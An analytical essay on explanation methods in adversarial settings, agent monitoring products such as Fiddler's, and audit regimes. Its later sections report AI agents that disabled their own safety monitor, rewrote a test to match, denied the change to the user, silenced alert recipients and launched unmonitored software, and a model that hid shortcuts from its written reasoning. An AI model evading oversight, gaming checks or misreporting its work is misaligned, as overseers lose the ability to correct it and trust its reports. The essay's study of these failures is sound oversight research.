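A company debugging its own model wants the most revealing explanation possible, but a bank that has refused a loan may not want to give one, because the applicant could use it to challenge the refusal. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) accept that post-hoc explanation methods are useful for debugging, but argue that they fail when the two sides have conflicting interests, because the side whose decision could be challenged controls the explanation.

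The bank can influence the explanation without falsifying anything. It chooses the method, and when Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's predicted income, the explanations differed markedly. It also chooses the baseline, and in the earlier loan example that choice alone removed income from the reasons. The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. Researchers have also built discriminatory models whose explanations looked harmless, a risk Krishna and colleagues also mention.

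An auditor with access to the model and the data can check far more than an applicant can, by recomputing the attributions, trying other comparison groups and seeing whether the lender's choice was unusual. Bordt and colleagues agree that full access would expose a tampered explanation, but they say an auditor with even limited access should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups. Their argument is convincing for discrimination, where the lending study also found direct searches more useful than explanations, but less so for a single refusal, because the law requires the lender to give reasons and someone has to check them.

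This is the most important objection for Fiddler, because its customer is usually the party giving the explanation. Merrick and Taly's advice to choose the comparison group deliberately works well for someone who wants to know the answer, but it gives the same freedom to a lender with something to hide. A lender could limit that freedom by fixing the method and comparison group before seeing any results and recording later changes. Regulators could also set the comparison group.

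### Using a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organizations should use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or points systems. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model everywhere would be just as complex. She also disputed the common belief that understandable models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as income and debt.

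Results from Krishna and colleagues' test models give her argument some support. Logistic regression predicted the defendants' risk category with 84% accuracy, the same as the neural network. On the loan data it reached 74%, compared with 70% for the neural network and 75% for the best tree-based model. The datasets were small, and the loan figures come from only 200 test cases. The lending study, which used much richer data, found that complex models were more accurate. Where such a gap is real, using the simpler model also harms applicants, because lenders with a less accurate model turn away more people who would have repaid.

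A readable model removes much of the difficulty. Anyone with the points table can work out how a higher income would change the result, which they cannot learn from an attribution. The lender would still have to choose a baseline to identify the main features behind a refusal. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested such models where the two sides' interests conflict.

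### What financial supervisors say

Supervisors know about these weaknesses and have not rejected the tools. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among the limits of current methods. It also reviews model risk rules from authorities in five countries. Many of these rules imply that a firm must be able to explain its models, for instance by requiring it to document their logic, but only a couple mention explainability.

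Writing in their own names, they suggest that supervisors could accept complex models that are hard to explain if those models perform better and firms add adequate safeguards. They would be stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, where supervisors might allow complex models only for certain risks or set a minimum for the resulting capital figure.

The paper also summarizes 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Under that guidance, an insurer's use of a complex system could depend on whether it also uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME and considers their limitations. If the risks are high or the tools are too limited, the insurer could consider a simpler model. The guidance includes LIME even though it performed poorly on complex models in the lending study. A rule that required only "an explainability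 tool" would let a firm comply by using either LIME or Shapley values.

In February 2026, Raymond Sheh, a Johns Hopkins University researcher speaking for himself, gave American insurance regulators a more skeptical account. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, described how SHAP can score unrealistic combinations of features when it treats them as independent. To explain a prediction about a one-year-old, SHAP may run the model on imaginary one-year-olds of every height in the data, and it gives the six-foot ones more weight than the two-foot ones. The model has no data on six-foot babies, so its output for them is likely to be arbitrary, but SHAP still includes that output in the average. Sheh suggested comparing only with real cases, or choosing a model that people can read without a separate explanation.

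## Whether monitoring products make AI safer or mainly serve compliance

Feature attributions suit a model that turns a row of numbers into a score. An AI agent reads documents, writes text and operates other software, so Fiddler's products for agents mostly record and filter what happens. These products' effect on safety depends on what the records contain and whether anyone who can change the system reads them.

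### Following one request

Fiddler sorts its records into five levels: application, session, agent, trace and span. A trace covers one task, and a span covers one operation within it, such as a search. The chipmaker AMD, which announced a collaboration with Fiddler in November 2026, said one request to a company's agent can involve hundreds of operations, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026).

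Suppose a loan officer asks a bank's agent whether a self-employed applicant has sent enough paperwork. The bank used to require one year of tax returns and now requires two, but nobody has deleted the old policy. The trace would contain three main spans.

| Span | What the trace records | Ordinary system check |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | A search for the income rules returns the old policy | Search worked |
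| Model call | The model receives the question and the old policy, and answers that one year is enough | Model replied on time |
| Action | The agent marks the application complete | Loan system accepted the change |

Ordinary checks test whether each piece of software responds quickly and without errors, and here every piece did. The trace shows the old policy in the retrieval span and shows that the model followed the text it received, so the bank should fix its document store, not the model. Without the trace, the bank would know only that a file was wrongly approved, with several possible causes.

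People cannot read every trace when each request involves hundreds of operations, so Fiddler offers more than 100 ready-made and custom metrics, with alerts when one of them worsens. A picture of its dashboard includes a "faithfulness score". In monitoring software for language models, this usually measures whether an answer agrees with the documents the model received, not whether an explanation matches what the model computes. The loan agent's answer agrees perfectly with the old policy, so it would probably score well. An alert for out-of-date documents would catch the mistake, but only if someone at the bank had set one up.

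### Guardrails and the Centor models

Guardrails can act before any harm occurs. Fiddler's check for toxic content, personal or health data, jailbreaks (a user's attempts to get the model to ignore its restrictions), and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that the agent reads). Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, reports that Fiddler does this filtering with its own models, called Centor, and that the company puts the added delay at under 80 milliseconds.

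That figure measures speed. To judge accuracy, a buyer needs to know how many harmful messages get through and how many harmless ones the filter blocks. Even a small rate of wrongful blocking matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of other messages will stop 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about nine in ten of the messages it blocks are harmless. A company frustrated by this might loosen the filter and let more attacks through.

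Fiddler has published its own comparison, the *2025 Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Report*. A seller's comparison is a reasonable place to start, but the choice of test messages can decide which product wins. Buyers would learn more from an independent test that used messages from their own business and attackers who adapt to the filter. Even a perfect text filter would have missed the loan error, since the old policy contained nothing toxic, private or malicious.

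### The flight recorder

CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's software under the name Falcon Observe. It did not disclose the purchase price; the reported figure comes from the Wall Street Journal. The purchase was still pending on November 17, and CrowdStrike expected to complete it in the fiscal quarter ending in January 2027.

CrowdStrike (2026) promised customers a full view of their agents' actions. When an agent did something, customers would be able to "understand why it acted" and show that it had "stayed within its task". George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent", as Otto reports, and said that "the model did it" is no answer to a regulator or a board.

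Events at OpenAI a month earlier support the sellers' case. OpenAI had asked an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model to move some software to a new setup, copying an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents then took that as permission to drop the monitor. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the two agents also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. Astra reported the work as finished without mentioning any of this. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

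If the user had seen only the agent's own report, they would have had no reason to doubt it. A record of the actual code changes shows whether the report is accurate. OpenAI was using its own monitoring, so the episode does not test Fiddler's product, but it is a good reason to keep a record that the agent did not write.

Another episode from the same month shows that a record may not help if nobody is alerted to it. A researcher told an agent not to post messages while it searched Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent eventually applied this instruction to automatic safety alerts as well, and its subagent emptied the lists of people who received them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody was notified. OpenAI gave neither episode its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic system stopped either agent.

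OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. This is a problem for CrowdStrike's promise of proof that an agent "stayed within its task". The agent's trace could look complete and include the launch, but it would omit everything the new software did afterwards. To prove that an agent did nothing beyond what was recorded, a customer would need to show that the record covers everything the agent could start.

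Monitoring may also catch a problem too late. OpenAI offers misalignment monitoring to outside developers too, and its *Misalignment monitoring* warns them that an action may be complete before the monitor finds a problem, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier steps. Fiddler advertises the ability to pause or reroute agents, and CrowdStrike has announced a separate "kill switch" that lets people shut one down. These controls help only if the alarm comes early enough. A person may need to approve payments beforehand to keep money from going to the wrong account, while an alert a minute later may be soon enough for a badly worded draft.

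Kurtz's comparison to a flight recorder also leaves out who reads the data. After a crash, accident investigators take the recorder and analyze it, and the airline cannot withhold the data. Fiddler's customers normally hold their own records. Those records help make a customer accountable to others only if a court, regulator or contract can force the customer to hand them over.

### What written reasoning leaves out

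Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can include that text if the model's supplier makes it available. The text looks like the "why" that CrowdStrike promises. It is closer to the model's workings than an explanation that separate software produces afterwards, but it can still omit factors that influenced the model's action.

Google reported in October 2026 that, during one training run for its Gemini models, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement, when much of the change was in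 what the model wrote down.

The figures come from one training accident, which Google cites as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. They show that written reasoning can become less informative without any visible sign, but not how often a customer's agent hides its reasons. A company that buys access to a model has little way of knowing how its supplier trained it. Better behavior also does not guarantee clearer reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model respects safety restrictions more than an earlier one did, but that its reasoning is harder to monitor.

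A trace is still useful when an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention what it did. If an agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, the action span records the edit whatever the agent wrote about it. Investigators can often establish what happened this way but remain unsure why. OpenAI was in this position after the October episodes. It had built the models and could examine their internals, yet it had no "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Its researchers planned to run paired tests, restart the agents from the same point to see how often they did the same thing, and probe the models' internal activity. Fiddler's customers can run some such tests on their own agents, but most could not examine the internals of a model they rent. Fiddler can therefore largely deliver on its promise to let customers "see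 what it did", but helping them "understand why it acted" requires much more than a trace can establish.

### The charge of explainability washing

Critics of such products also worry about explainability washing, which means presenting explanations to make a system look accountable when they do not allow anyone to hold its owner to account. The charge grows out of research on who controls the evidence. Bordt and colleagues made the argument about explanations of single decisions, and the title of *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public agencies about their AI, raises the same suspicion. Applied to monitoring, the complaint is that the buyer pays for the product, picks the measures and keeps the results. Without lying, a lender can track 20 metrics on which its model does well and never set up one on which it does poorly.

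Fiddler's public evidence does little to show that its products make AI safer rather than mainly serving compliance. Its best-known customer is probably the US Navy, and the headline of that case study is a 97% cut in the time needed to update the Navy's ATR models. ATR normally stands for automatic target recognition, software that picks out objects such as mines in sensor data. Faster updates could improve safety, because a model that keeps missing a new type of mine does less harm if engineers can correct it quickly. But they also spread a bad update faster. To show a safety gain, the Navy would have to report how many mines the models missed before and after adopting Fiddler, and how many faulty updates the monitoring caught. In another case study headline, Fiddler claims to have helped the advertising company Integral Ad Science scale "transparent and compliant" products. Both headlines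 describe benefits that a buyer would pay for, without measuring harm.

### Evidence for auditors

A more basic problem with Fiddler's promise of audit evidence is that it cited guidance no longer in force. In November 2026, Fiddler still told customers on its product page that it could generate evidence in line with SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on how banks should manage model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) had replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, and two other banking regulators adopted the same text.

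The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so it sets no expectations for the agent traces that Fiddler now promotes. It does apply to conventional models such as credit scores, mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even there it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the OCC, which regulates national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

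The guidance keeps some of the old substance. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. Fiddler can supply these experts with charts and records, but the bank has to make sure they have that independence and influence. The guidance also says interpretability measures may be more practical than theory for checking some models. It calls for banks, or outsiders they hire, to validate vendors' products even when the vendor keeps its code secret. By the same logic, a bank that relies on Fiddler's attributions to approve a credit model ought to test the attributions too.

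### New York's experience with audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, goes further than private monitoring. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Its main requirements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, are that employers commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. Violations can bring civil penalties. In principle, the law gives applicants and the city information that would stay inside the company if it used only a private dashboard.

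*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under it. A missing audit may mean a violation, a tool outside the law's definition or no tool at all.

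In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025. State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and also faulted the handling of complaints. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, which is also when applicants have the least reason to complain.

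Even a published audit can lack rigor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may leave some historical data out of the audit if they disclose this. Companies have also begun to automate audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to streamline compliance with the law's minimum tests. Although their firm sells compliance services, they also list unresolved problems with the law, including the reliability of the data.

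New York's law imposes a public duty on employers, requires an outside auditor and lets a regulator penalize violations, yet it produced little scrutiny in its first two years. A Fiddler customer not covered by such a law faces none of these pressures. The comparison suggests that better monitoring software would not have fixed New York's main problem, which was that nobody was checking effectively whether employers complied.

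### Whether compliance spending pays for safety

Defenders have a good reply to the washing charge, which is that monitoring bought for compliance can also improve safety. Safety teams often struggle to justify spending on failures that have not happened, whereas a bank's compliance department has a budget and a deadline. If that department pays for traces to satisfy an auditor, engineers can use them to find the outdated loan policy. A company that installs monitoring for appearances may find it awkward to ignore a red alert, particularly if a court could later obtain the record. Even New York's thin audits gave researchers and state auditors something to check.

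The argument is strongest where the auditor and the engineer need the same information, such as which document the agent used. But an auditor may be satisfied with proof that the bank has a monitoring policy, while the engineer needs to know how many bad answers the monitor misses. Companies that buy software for compliance tend to buy what the auditor asks for, and they may stop spending when the rules are relaxed, as the American banking guidance was in April 2026. A fair test would compare similar teams with and without the software on how many errors reached customers and how long each took to fix, not on how quickly they updated models or how complete their audit files were.

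### Everyday failures and severe risks

"AI safety" covers two sets of problems, and Fiddler's products mostly address the more ordinary one. Companies that use AI every day face wrong answers, leaked personal data, biased scores and models that get worse as conditions change. Traces, alerts and filters are sensible tools for these problems, and if they work, they benefit the people such failures harm.

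Developers of the most capable models also worry about severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting beyond human control. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes independent outside testing and addresses whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly. A developer needs to do much of this work before release and with access to the model itself. Fiddler's software at a bank monitors only the bank's own agents, so it would record nothing if a criminal used the same model through another account.

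The two sets of problems overlap where agents have wide permissions. Google lists monitoring among its safeguards, and the OpenAI agents that weakened their monitors were doing the kind of routine engineering work that many companies now give to agents. A Fiddler customer could face the same behavior on a smaller scale, and a trace stored where the agent cannot alter it would help uncover that behavior. Blocking it requires limiting the agent's permissions, so that an agent told to copy some code cannot also switch off the software that monitors it.
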